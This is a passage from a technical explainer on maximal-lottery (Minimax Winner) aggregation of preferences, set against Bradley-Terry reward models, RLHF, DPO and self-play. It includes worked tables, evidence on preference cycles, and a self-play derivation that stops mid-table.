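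Maura-Rivero and colleagues say that the rule is independent "in a probabilistic sense", citing the Arrow result. That result guarantees that the group's preference between two given lotteries stays the same when other options are added. In the worked example, the group still prefers a to b by the same margin after c arrives. But the lottery the group likes best depends on which rivals are available.

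The chosen lottery does satisfy a weaker condition called agenda-consistency. A Minimax Winner remains a winner when any options to which it gives zero probability are removed. If the same lottery wins in two sets of options, it also wins in the combined set. Both properties follow from the definition, which sets one condition for each rival option.

A new option therefore leaves the current winner in place unless it beats that winner more than half the time. In the table, c beats a every time, so it is hard to call c irrelevant. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give an example in which the winner stays in place. Three of five people prefer blue to red, and two prefer red to blue. Green is then added, and the first three rank it last while the other two rank it between red and blue. Blue still beats both other colours, so it remains the Minimax Winner, whereas they show that a standard reward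 model would switch to red.

Brandl and Brandt give an example in which the winner must randomize over several options. A hundred delegates choose among four budgets, and majority preferences form a cycle among A, B and C. The Minimax Winner assigns probability 1/6 to A, 1/6 to B, 2/3 to C and 0 to D. Withdrawing D does not change these probabilities, even though a majority prefers D to B.

### Monotonicity and misreporting

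An option's probability can fall when raters come to like it more. In the worked example, option a became less likely when its lead over b grew. The same effect can occur with consistent raters, and it gives them a reason to lie.

Suppose seven raters rank the options a, b, c; ten rank them b, c, a; and eight rank them c, a, b. A 26th rater's true ranking is a, b, c. The table shows the Minimax Winner for two rankings this rater could report.

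| Report of the 26th rater | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c (true) | 5/13 | 5/13 | 3/13 |
| b, a, c (false) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/6 |

Moving *a* down to second place raises its probability from about 38% to 42% and lowers the probability of the rater's last choice from 23% to 17%. The rater gains no matter how strongly they prefer one option to another.

The ratio between a and b stays the same in this example. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, who compared the versions of the rule, show that moving a above b can never reduce a's probability relative to b's. Brandt's *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* has a table of eleven voting paradoxes that marks the rule as free of all of them, but brackets the entry for this one.

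Every reasonable alternative has a drawback. Allan Gibbard's work from 1977 implies that random dictatorship is the only rule that never rewards a false report and never chooses an option that everyone ranks below another. But it does not guarantee that a majority's favourite wins. *Incentives in Social Decision Schemes with Pairwise Comparison Preferences* (2022) gives an example in which an absolute majority ranks option *a* first, but random dictatorship chooses it only 3/5 of the time.

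Brandl and colleagues note that nobody can manipulate the Minimax Winner when there is a strict Condorcet winner. This is true if raters only ask whether a lottery is more likely to give them something better than something worse, but not for all raters who weigh how much they would gain or lose.

Suppose three raters have the rankings a, b, c; b, a, c; and c, a, b, so that a is the Condorcet winner. If the second rater reports b, c, a instead, majorities prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, and each option is chosen with probability 1/3. The second rater is now equally likely to get something better than a and something worse. If they strongly prefer b to a and barely prefer a to c, they benefit from lying.

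Misreporting of this kind requires good information about everyone else's votes. A paid rater working through isolated comparisons presumably doesn't have it, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have more.

### Letting chance decide

Many people would object to making a single important decision by lottery. Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing a US president this way would be highly controversial and that many would consider it a failure of democracy. A cautious voter may also prefer a guaranteed mediocre outcome to a lottery that is better on average, because good and bad luck can't even out over a single decision.

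The basic argument for lotteries is that if half the voters want a and half want b, no fixed choice treats them equally. Brandl and colleagues extend this reasoning to cycles, which Condorcet also regarded as having no clear winner. The Minimax Winner requires a lottery only when there is no Condorcet winner, whereas random dictatorship gives some probability to every voter's favourite, even in a lopsided election. Public opinion on lotteries varies. Ancient Athenians chose officials by lot and regarded this as a mark of democracy.

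Random selection is easier to accept when it is repeated. Brandl and colleagues suggest using the rule for coworkers who choose a lunch venue every day, or for a radio station that plays songs according to its listeners' preferences. Over many draws, each option is chosen roughly in proportion to its probability, and someone who dislikes today's choice may like tomorrow's.

A language model also answers the same question many times, but usually for different people. If 600 users ask the question in the worked example, about 250 will get a, 250 will get b and 100 will get c. The developer sees those proportions, but a user who asks once gets a single draw, much like a voter in a one-off election. If the question is about a medical decision, it doesn't help that user that others got a different answer.

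Randomness also makes a model harder to check. A tester who samples ten answers to this question has a 16% chance of never seeing c. A fixed answer would be easier to check, but every user would get that answer, and in a strict cycle there is always another answer that most raters prefer to it.

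## What a reward model selects from the same preferences

Standard RLHF and the Minimax Winner select options by different rules. If raters compare every pair of options equally often, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks the options by Borda score, or average win rate. The top-ranked option may lose a direct vote against another option, even when the preferences contain no cycle.

### Why the scores follow average win rates

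Raising one option's score, r(x), increases the predicted probability that x wins against every rival. This improves the fit to the raters' choices if the model predicts too few wins for x, and worsens it if the model predicts too many. At the best fit, the errors for x cancel out:

Σ predicted Pr(x preferred to y) = Σ observed Pr(x preferred to y)

Both sums run over all options y, and x counts as winning half the time against itself. Only the totals have to match, so every individual prediction may be wrong. An option with a higher score is predicted to do better against every opponent, so its predicted total is also higher. Because the predicted totals match the observed ones, the scores rank the options by their observed wins.

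Halpern and colleagues trace this equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo and say Bradley and Terry were among those who later rediscovered it. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the result to RLHF and shows that it holds whatever makes the comparisons inconsistent, such as different raters, different instructions or one rater's changing mood.

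They also tested the result on synthetic options numbered from 0 to 1. Every rater values an option below 0.8 at its own number. Above 0.8, half the raters value an option at twice its number and the other half value it at zero. The average value rises with the number across the whole range, but the Borda score drops from about 0.9 to 0.45 at 0.8, because half the raters prefer almost any option below 0.8 to one above it. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores.

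The proof assumes unlimited comparisons and a model that can give each option any score. It also adds a small penalty on large scores, since an option that always won would otherwise have no finite best score.

Real reward models are less flexible because they calculate all their scores from the same parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a model whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features can rank y above x even when every rater prefers x. This can happen when fitting other comparisons moves the shared weights toward values that score y above x. With unrestricted scores and consistent raters, x would always rank higher because its average win rate would be higher.

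### Different winners without a cycle

In the colour example from Maura-Rivero and colleagues, two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Each cell of the table shows how many people prefer the row colour to the column colour.

| | vs red | vs green | vs blue | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

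The Minimax Winner is blue, which beats both other colours by three votes to two. A reward model fitted to evenly sampled comparisons from this group ranks red first, because red's unanimous win over green outweighs its narrow loss to blue. The model predicts that people prefer red to blue 58% of the time, but the true figure is 40%.

One argument for choosing red is that nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda rule favours options that most people find acceptable over options that have only a narrow majority behind them. Critics of the rule reply that this rewards bland answers.

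Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda rule also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. If two of blue's three supporters falsely rank green above red, red's total falls to 5 while blue's stays at 6, so the reward model ranks blue first. Blue is the Minimax Winner even when these supporters report their preferences truthfully.

The two rules agree when the Bradley-Terry model describes the preferences correctly, because the option with the highest true score then beats every other option and has the highest average win rate. The colour example doesn't fit the model. If 60% of people prefer blue to red and everyone prefers red to green, the model implies that nearly everyone prefers blue to green, but only 60% do.

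The result also changes if the developer replaces the votes on each pair with a majority label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the reward model then ranks options by Copeland score, the number of majority contests each option wins. Blue would come first, with two wins to red's one. But in a three-way cycle, the scores would all be equal and noise would determine the order.

### How sampling changes the ranking

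Developers rarely compare every pair equally often, because they usually sample responses from a language model, which produces some much more often than others. Halpern and colleagues give a version of the Borda result for this case. If the developer draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution, the reward model ranks responses by their win rate against a random draw from that distribution.

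In the colour example, the ranking depends on how often green appears among the sampled responses, even though people's preferences stay the same. If green makes up more than a fifth of the responses, red ranks first because it has many easy wins. Below a fifth, blue ranks first.

Paraphrases can have the same effect. Suppose the developer samples evenly from a list with one wording of each colour, so that red ranks first. Adding a second wording of both red and blue reduces green's share to a fifth, and red and blue tie. Adding a third wording of both puts blue ahead. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives a response less weight when the list contains many similar ones, but the developer still has to decide which responses count as similar.

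If the developer chooses pairs in some other way, average win rates may not determine the ranking. The model's scores depend on the strength of the opposition, so when strong answers mostly face other strong answers, one of them can win less often than another answer and still get a higher score.

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) recommends replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one the rater will choose. Sampling a pair more often makes the model's estimate of the margin between the two responses more accurate, but doesn't change the margin itself.

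### The reward model for the worked example

In the worked example, the Borda scores are 0.35 for a, 0.65 for b and 0.5 for c, counting only contests between different options. If pairs are sampled evenly, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about −0.42 for a, 0.42 for b and 0 for c.

| Comparison | Raters' choices | Reward model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a preferred to b | 70% | 30% |
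| b preferred to c | 100% | 60% |
| c preferred to a | 100% | 60% |

The predicted and actual win totals must match for each option. For example, a has 0.7 wins in its two contests, and the model predicts 0.3 + 0.4. But the model predicts the wrong winner between a and b. Because b's win over c and c's win over a are larger than a's win over b, the model scores b above c and c above a, which forces it to score b above a.

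A policy that maximises the reward therefore always gives b, which loses to a 70% of the time.

Swamy and colleagues call b the unique "Copeland Winner" of this table, but in their sense of the term, that means the Borda winner.

### Why no penalty strength gives the Minimax Winner

In practice, RLHF usually applies the KL penalty as well. If training finds the best possible policy, each option's probability is proportional to

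reference probability × exp(r / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. A small λ concentrates the policy on the highest-scoring option, and a large λ keeps it close to the reference policy. It might seem that some value in between would produce the Minimax Winner.

Swamy and colleagues prove in Theorem 2.4 that, for some preference function and some reference policy, neither RLHF nor a related method called Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) produces the Minimax Winner. The worked example proves this when the reference policy gives each option a probability of 1/3.

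The reference probabilities are equal, so the policy's probabilities follow the order of the scores. For every finite λ above 0, b is more likely than c, and c is more likely than a. At the two extremes of λ, the policy either always gives b or stays at 1/3 each. No value of λ produces the Minimax Winner, which gives a and b a probability of 5/12 each and c a probability of 1/6.

The next table gives the policy for several penalty strengths. The last column shows how often raters prefer the best rival option to a random draw from the policy.

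| Policy | a | b | c | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 10 | 32% | 35% | 33% | 60% |
| λ = 1 | 21% | 48% | 31% | 62% |
| λ = 0.27 | 4% | 79% | 17% | 58% |
| λ = 0.1 | under 1% | 98% | 2% | 69% |
| Minimax Winner | 42% | 42% | 17% | 50% |

A penalty of about 0.27 gives the policy its highest worst-case win rate, but some rival still wins about 58% of comparisons against it. Strengthening the penalty doesn't steadily improve the policy, because a stronger penalty only pulls the probabilities back towards the reference policy.

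DPO skips the separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons. It treats the policy as though it came from RLHF, which gives each output an implied score:

implied score = λ × log(policy probability / reference probability)

Training adjusts the policy until the Bradley-Terry formula, applied to these implied scores, fits the raters' choices as closely as possible. With a uniform reference policy, any set of scores is implied by some policy, up to an added constant that has no effect. The best fit therefore has the same scores as before, and DPO ends with the same policy as RLHF, again with the order b, c, a.

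Swamy and colleagues prove this slightly differently. For RLHF, they assume a score of 1 for b and 0 for both a and c, although an actual fit puts c above a. For DPO, they show that the Minimax Winner fits the comparisons worse than the uniform policy. The Minimax Winner gives a and b the same implied score, above c's. This improves the prediction that b beats c but worsens the prediction that c beats a, and the second effect is larger.

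The theorem shows that RLHF can miss the Minimax Winner, but not that it always does. When a Condorcet winner also has the highest Borda score, a weak enough penalty brings RLHF as close to the Minimax Winner as we like. In the worked example, a different reference policy could also happen to produce the right mixture. But the developer could choose that policy deliberately only if they already knew the Minimax Winner.

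### Nearly balanced cycles

Munos and colleagues show how a small change in the rater population can reverse a reward model's choice. Suppose one group of raters prefers e to d, a second prefers d to f, and a third prefers f to e. Each group is indifferent between the two options in every other pair. The table shows the results for two slightly different populations.

| Group sizes | Minimax Winner (d, e, f) | Option with the highest reward |
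|---|---|---|
| 32%, 34%, 34% | 34%, 34%, 32% | d |
| 36%, 32%, 32% | 32%, 32%, 36% | e |

When 4% of all raters move into the first group, the Minimax Winner's probabilities change by at most four percentage points, while a policy that maximises the reward switches from always giving d to always giving e.

Munos and colleagues present this as evidence that the equilibrium is less sensitive to the mix of raters. That is true in this cycle, but when there are only two options and raters are split almost evenly, a small change in the mix can also switch the Minimax Winner from one option to the other.

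### An experiment with three colours

Maura-Rivero and colleagues tested the colour example on Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google. They asked it to choose its favourite colour and trained it on the preferences of imaginary populations. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by picking two colours at random, picking a person and recording which colour that person preferred.

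They trained one copy of the model as a reward model, then used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to train a second copy to earn high scores from it. They trained a third copy with SPO, the self-play method of Swamy and colleagues, which rewards an output for beating the policy's other outputs.

| Population | Reward model and PPO | SPO |
|---|---|---|
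| Two rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| Two prefer red to blue; three prefer blue to red | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three people whose rankings form a cycle | Green every time | About 33% for each colour |

The first two results match the Borda scores and the Minimax Winner exactly. In the cycle, all three colours have equal Borda scores, so the choice of green was arbitrary. Raters compared each pair about 680 times, giving each win rate a typical sampling error of nearly two percentage points. Neither method used a KL penalty, so even a small difference between the scores could lead the policy to choose only one colour.

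The experiment shows that ordinary training can follow the theory, and that a language model can keep mixing three answers instead of settling on one. It shows very little else, because the model answered a single prompt with one of three words, and a linear program could have found the right probabilities immediately. A useful chatbot has to generalise from a few comparisons to prompts and responses that no rater has seen.

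The comparison between the methods was also uneven. The PPO policy learned from a fitted reward model, while SPO used the vote shares in the dataset directly. A hand-written rule made any listed colour beat any other output, and the researchers made 10% of each SPO batch an even sample of the three colours, which helped the policy keep exploring. SPO also trained for 30 epochs (passes through the data) and PPO for four. These differences probably don't explain why PPO chose red, since the Borda result predicts it, but they make the experiment weak evidence about which method is easier to train.

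### Refitting the reward model on fresh outputs

Instead of fitting the reward model once, some developers collect new comparisons as the policy changes and refit it. This changes the target, because a reward model ranks options by their win rate against the responses in its training data. If those responses all come from the current policy, the highest scores go to the options that most often beat that policy's responses.

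The table shows this for the worked example. Each row gives a current policy and the win rate of each option against it, counting ties as half a win.

| Current policy (a, b, c) | Win rate of a | Win rate of b | Win rate of c | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.50 | b |
| 10%, 80%, 10% | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.15 | a |
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.85 | c |
| 10%, 10%, 80% | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.50 | b |
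| 5/12, 5/12, 1/6 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Tie |

When training starts from the uniform policy, the first reward model ranks b highest. Once the policy mostly gives b, a refitted model ranks a highest. The next ranks c highest, and the one after that ranks b highest again. A sequence of reward models can follow the cycle, although no single one can represent it.

The last row shows the win rates against the Minimax Winner, which are all equal. The refitted scores are then equal too, so training cannot raise the policy's average score by changing it.

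The policy may circle this point without settling there, but its average over time can still come close. If some option regularly beat that average, it would tend to get high scores in the successive reward models and gain probability until it lost its advantage. Swamy and colleagues therefore suggest that RLHF or DPO may find the Minimax Winner on average if the developer collects comparisons from the current policy and updates the reward model often enough. The policy must also change gradually. If it jumped to the top-ranked option each time, it would soon stop producing the others, so new comparisons would contain no information about them.

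This didn't work in their experiment. They used several three-option cycles with different margins and refitted the reward model after every 16 policy updates. The average of the policy's choices over 50 million steps was usually close to a single option and far from the Minimax Winner, even with a larger bonus for keeping the policy random. Refitting less often made the policy settle early on an arbitrary option, while refitting more often made training unstable.

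## How often preferences form cycles

The Minimax Winner has to mix options only when every option loses to some other one, so the case for randomising depends partly on how common cycles are. Researchers have reported cycles in people's choices between lotteries, in comparisons of search engines and in the judgements of language models. But noise could explain many of these cycles, and little is known about how often they occur among people who compare chatbot responses.

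### Cycles caused by sampling error

A finite dataset can contain a cycle even when the underlying preferences don't. If raters are evenly split on each pair among three options, each majority in the data is effectively a coin toss. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles (one in each direction), so a cycle appears 25% of the time. Ten evenly matched options form 120 groups of three, so chance alone would produce about 30 cycles.

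Real differences between the options make cycles less likely only if there is enough data. Suppose raters prefer a to b 55% of the time, b to c 55% of the time and a to c 60% of the time. A Bradley-Terry model can represent these preferences almost exactly, but the majorities in a sample can still form a cycle. The table shows how often this would happen.

| Judgements per pair | Chance of a spurious cycle |
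|---|---|
| 1 | 24% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 101 | 4% |
| 1,001 | under 0.001% |

A cycle is real only if all three true margins are positive, so a simple test checks each margin separately and accepts the cycle only if none of the three could easily be due to chance. With 100 independent judgements per pair, the winner of each pair would need at least 59 votes to pass at the usual 5% level. Anyone who searches many groups of three and tests the most striking one will still find false cycles, so the test needs new judgements that were not used in the search.

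Different patterns of win rates also rule out different explanations.

| a over b | b over c | c over a | What the pattern rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 40% | One score per option plus independent noise of the same kind for each |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | Any scores that agree with all three majorities |
| 70% | 100% | 100% | Any group of consistent raters |

The first row has no cycle, because a beats c 60% of the time. But if each option had one score and the noise were the same for all of them, a would beat c at least 70% of the time. A consistent ranking can agree with at most two of "a over b", "b over c" and "c over a", so the three win rates from a group of consistent raters can add up to at most 200%. In the third row, which is the worked example, they add up to 270%.

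### Individual people

The best-known evidence that individuals have cyclic preferences comes from Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. Tversky had people choose repeatedly between lotteries, and argued that some of them ignored small differences on one attribute but not large ones, like the person choosing a flat. Because people often answer the same question differently on different occasions, he treated x as preferred to y if a person chose x at least half the time, and looked for cycles in those preferences.

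This method can find a cycle in the choices of someone whose preferences are never cyclic. A person who switches between the three raters' rankings as their mood changes is consistent at every moment, but their choices pooled over time form the same cycle as the three raters' votes. Kenneth May discussed such mixtures in 1954.

In *Transitivity of Preferences*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011) reconsidered Tversky's data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals. They found that many of the sets of choices could have come from a mixture of consistent rankings, and concluded that there was no unambiguous evidence of intransitive preferences in individuals. According to *Risky Decision Making* (2016), later attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed, and few of the participants behaved as his theory predicted.

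Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, are more favourable to Tversky. They used data from six replications to fit a model of how people compare lotteries, and found that many individuals violated his criterion in predictable ways. Both sides could be right. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 60% of the time, the win rates violate Tversky's criterion but could still come from a mixture of consistent rankings.

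The dispute matters more for psychology than for training a policy. A person whose moods change and a person with truly cyclic preferences can produce the same cyclic margins, and no reward model can match those majorities. Sampling error is a more serious objection, because it would mean that the true margins contain no cycle.

### Search engines

Dudík and colleagues looked for cycles among 136 rankers (rules for ordering web pages) from a Microsoft dataset. They compared two rankers by interleaving their results into one list and simulating which results a user would click. They then drew random subsets of the rankers and computed the Minimax Winner for more than a million preference matrices.

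The Minimax Winner consisted of either one ranker or three in the vast majority of cases. Fewer than 0.03% of the matrices required a mixture of five, and none required more. When there are no ties, a Minimax Winner that combines several rankers means there is no Condorcet winner. A plot by Dudík and colleagues shows that the share of subsets with a Condorcet winner drops rapidly as the number of rankers in the subset grows.

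In *Copeland Dueling Bandits*, Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues (2015) also say that problems without a Condorcet winner occur regularly in this kind of data. This concerned them because many algorithms for comparing rankers assume such a winner exists and may never reach a decision without one, and in industry each comparison can be a costly live experiment.

A single cycle can be enough to cause this. *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits* (2016) gives Copeland scores for 16 rankers from the same dataset, chosen to have no Condorcet winner. Three of them beat 14 of the other 15, and the remaining 13 have scores of 12, 11, 10 and so on down to 0. The top three must form a cycle, since each has only one loss and their three contests with each other account for all of those losses. The other 13 can be ranked without any cycles, so the top three are the only cycle among the 560 possible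 groups of three.

These cycles are unlikely to be ties, because the experimenters had removed rankers whose win rates were within 0.3 percentage points of 50%. The results show how cycles can arise when a comparison averages over many searches, but the clicks were simulated, so they don't measure how often people's judgements of chatbot responses would form cycles.

### Language models as judges

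Developers often use a language model instead of human raters to choose the better of two responses. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges on responses to instructions from AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. They showed each pair of responses in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the results. The table gives the percentage of instructions on which each judge's preferences among three models' responses were intransitive.

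| Models whose responses were compared | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clear gaps in quality | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Best clearly ahead, other two similar | 5.96% | 22.48% |
| Best two similar, third clearly behind | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| All three similar | 8.45% | 20.87% |

A judge that tossed a coin for every pair would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't tell the responses apart and relied on biases, such as favouring a response because of its position. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed cycles most often when all three models were similar, which is also when noise should produce the most cycles. Each row covers only one set of three models, though, and both judges are now several generations old.

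Xu and colleagues found no cycles among 20 models when they averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions. This is reassuring for a leaderboard, but a chatbot answers one prompt at a time, so the rate of cycles on individual instructions matters more for training.

More accurate judges can have more cycles in their preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports that asking judges to reason step by step before choosing between two responses made them more accurate but also more intransitive. It also reports that GPT-4o was less intransitive than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B.

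Some reports of frequent cycles don't measure how often preferences form cycles. In *Beyond Arrow* (2026), the voters are metrics such as accuracy, running time and output length, and they vote on which language model is better. The paper reports at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. But it searched every combination of three metrics from a list of six, and counted a subject if any three models formed a cycle under any combination. The result shows that cycles are easy to find when metrics conflict, but it is weak evidence of how often they occur.

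### Several orderings inside one model

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested more directly whether noise can explain the inconsistencies. Seven open-weight models compared jokes, US cities by population, isotopes by half-life, and people in Moral Machine dilemmas, where a runaway car must hit one of two people. The models repeatedly judged all 1,225 pairs in each set of 50 items, with four versions of the prompt and both orders of presentation.

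The researchers measured how far the win rates fell short of what a single score per item would require. If a beats b and b beats c, the shortfall is

max(Pr(a over b), Pr(b over c)) − Pr(a over c)

or zero if this is negative. In the first row of the earlier table of patterns, it is 0.7 − 0.6 = 0.1.

Sampling error also produces shortfalls, so the researchers estimated how large these would be. They fitted a curve that predicts each win rate from the difference between two items' Borda scores, requiring only that a bigger difference never lowers the predicted win rate. They then simulated 1,000 datasets from the curve, each with as many comparisons as the real data. The real shortfalls were significantly larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case, and this held when the researchers analyzed one prompt and one order at a time. The average excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B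 on cities to about 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the moral dilemmas.

These violations are strong evidence against a single score with simple noise, but they aren't necessarily cycles, since a win rate can be lower than such a score requires without forming one. Some violations are cycles, though. For example, GPT-OSS 20B would sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

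Chawla and colleagues propose that a model contains several consistent orderings and uses different ones on different occasions. A statistical model based on this idea usually predicted unseen comparisons at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model. However, the idea doesn't explain Gemma 4 31B's moral choices, which failed the test for a single score even though the statistical model found only one ordering in them.

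The researchers also fitted their model to human answers to the moral dilemmas. An ordering that protects children and pregnant women accounted for 59% of the comparisons, one that protects high-status people for 26%, and a third ordering for 15%. If people always followed these orderings exactly, the majority's choice would match the first ordering in every comparison, so there would be no cycles. Disagreement about values therefore doesn't guarantee a cycle, although noisier choices could still produce one.

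For factual questions, a cycle can only be a mistake. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one. The Minimax Winner treats such errors like any other preferences, so a policy trained on this model's judgments could randomise between right and wrong answers.

### When there are many possible responses

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, argue that cycles are almost certain when there are enough responses. With only three responses, they drew the shares of raters holding each possible ranking at random, and about 6% of the resulting populations had cyclic preferences. For n responses and at least three raters, they prove that

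Pr(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ × exp(−c₂ × n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. One version of the theorem assumes that every ranking is equally likely. Another uses the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ and a rater builds a ranking from the top, choosing each next response with probability proportional to its weight. The weights must stay within fixed limits, and the constants depend on those limits and on the number of raters.

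The probability of a cycle rises quickly with the number of responses because each additional group of three is another chance for one to form. If three raters rank the responses at random, any three given responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. Three hundred responses can be divided into 100 separate groups of three, and the chance that none of these groups forms a cycle is (17/18)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.3%.

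The raters in this theorem are not very realistic. Each one draws a complete ranking independently from the same distribution, so there are no groups of people with shared values. The Luce model also implies that a random rater prefers x to y with probability

λ(x) / (λ(x) + λ(y))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula, with log λ as the score, so a reward model could represent the whole population perfectly. The cycles appear only because a finite number of raters voted. For any fixed set of responses whose weights all differ, the cycles would disappear as more raters joined. They are therefore sampling error if the raters are a sample of the public, but real if the developer wants to satisfy those particular raters.

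The theorem also counts cycles that have no effect on the Minimax Winner. Liu and colleagues give an example in which three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them with between 51% and 53% of the vote, so the Minimax Winner always selects the fourth. They also prove that a Condorcet winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses, n, grows. With three raters, the probability that one exists shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n, but this result relies on the same assumptions about raters as the theorem.

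### Why human preference data rarely settle the question

Most human preference datasets contain too few comparisons to measure cycles. Chawla and colleagues used joke ratings from a collection of 4,030 jokes, in which each joke appears in 14 pairs and five people judged each pair. That covers about 28,000 of the 8.1 million possible pairs, so raters compared all three pairs in very few groups of three jokes. Five judgements per pair are also far too few to rule out noise as the cause of an apparent cycle.

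Some developers remove cycles before training. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) acknowledges that human preferences are often intransitive, but its method corrects or gives less weight to labels that form a cycle and contradict a trusted reward model. *ELSPR* (2025) treats intransitive judgements by language models as a fault in the training data. Removing cycles makes sense if they are mistakes, but a reward model cannot represent a cycle, so checking labels against one will also remove cycles that reflect real disagreement. Other researchers build preference models that can represent cycles, as Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) do in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*.

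To measure this directly, researchers could collect a few responses to each of many prompts and have many people compare every pair. Suppose three responses form a cycle in which each has a true win rate of 60% against the next. With 100 judgements per pair, the simple test described earlier would miss the cycle about three times in four. With 400 per pair it would nearly always find the cycle, but that would take 1,200 judgements for three responses to one prompt.

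## Computing the Minimax Winner by self-play

A linear program can find the Minimax Winner only when the table of margins is complete. Learning algorithms can approach it without the complete table by playing the game many times and adjusting to the results. This section still assumes a finite list of options, such as a set of answers.

### Two learners playing each other

Suppose a learner chooses a strategy p_t in each round t and then sees the reward r_t(x) that every option x would have earned in that round. Its regret after T rounds is

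regret = max over x of Σ r_t(x) − Σ r_t(p_t)

where both sums run over the T rounds and r_t(p_t) is the strategy's average reward. Regret is how much more the best single option, chosen in hindsight, would have earned. A no-regret algorithm keeps regret below a bound, Reg(T), that grows more slowly than T, so its regret per round approaches zero. This must hold for every possible sequence of rewards, because in a game the rewards depend on an opponent who may also be learning.

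Dudík and colleagues let two copies of such an algorithm play against each other, a method they call sparring. The first copy plays p_t and the second plays q_t. An option's reward is its margin against the opponent's current strategy.

Suppose both learners have an average regret of at most ε per round, and let p̄ and q̄ be the averages of their strategies over all rounds. Some option has a margin of at least 0 against q̄, since otherwise q̄ would beat every option and therefore itself. The first learner could have played that option in every round, so that learner's average reward is at least −ε. The game is zero-sum, so the second learner's average reward is at most ε, and no fixed option would have given the second learner an average of more than 2ε. An option's average reward against p_1, p_2 and so on equals its margin against p̄, so no option beats p̄ by a margin of more than 2ε.

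*Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (2014) had already proposed sparring as a heuristic, with a reward of 1 for the learner whose option won and 0 for the other. Sparring did extremely well in experiments, but there was no proof to explain why. Dudík and colleagues proved a guarantee the following year.

### Why one learner is enough

Training two neural networks against each other is known to be unstable and requires enough memory for both. Swamy and colleagues suggest that these problems may explain why sparring has been used little in practice. They prove that the second learner is unnecessary.

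The game has a solution in which both players use the same strategy, so the two learners have no need to differ. Give both the same algorithm and the same starting strategy. In the first round, option x earns P(x, q_1) for the first learner. For the second learner it earns −P(p_1, x), which equals P(x, p_1) by antisymmetry. Because p_1 = q_1, the two rewards are identical for every option. The learners therefore make the same update and start the second round with the same strategy, and the argument repeats for every later round. (If the algorithm uses random numbers, the two copies can share them.) The second learner only ever duplicates the first, so we can delete it and let the first play against its own current strategy:

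r_t(x) = P(x, p_t)

Theorem 2.3 of Swamy and colleagues says that the average strategy p̄ then has an equilibrium gap of at most 2Reg(T)/T. The gap is the amount the first player could gain by abandoning p̄ plus the amount the second player could gain:

gap = max over x of P(x, p̄) − min over y of P(p̄, y)

By antisymmetry, both players could gain the same amount by switching from p̄. A gap of e therefore means that no option has a margin above e/2 against p̄, or wins more than 1/2 + e/4 of comparisons with it. If e is 0.04, the limit is 51%. Dudík and colleagues use ε for the margin itself, so their ε is half this gap.

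There is also a shorter proof. Every strategy ties with itself, so the learner's total reward is exactly 0. Its regret is then just the total reward of the best fixed option, which is T times that option's margin against p̄. Dividing by T gives

best rival's margin against p̄ = regret / T

Any algorithm with low regret will therefore produce an approximate Minimax Winner. Swamy and colleagues note that earlier one-player methods for learning from comparisons relied on stronger assumptions, such as an underlying reward function. They call their method SPO and also apply it to whole trajectories.

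### Two rounds of Hedge

Hedge is a standard no-regret algorithm. It multiplies each option's probability by a factor that depends on the option's reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) × exp(η × r_t(x)) / Z_t

The step size η controls how quickly the strategy changes, and Z_t is the rescaling factor. The table shows two rounds on the worked example, starting from equal probabilities with η = 0.5.

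| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting strategy | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Rewards in round 1 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Factor, exp(0.5 × reward) | 0.905 | 1.105 | 1 |
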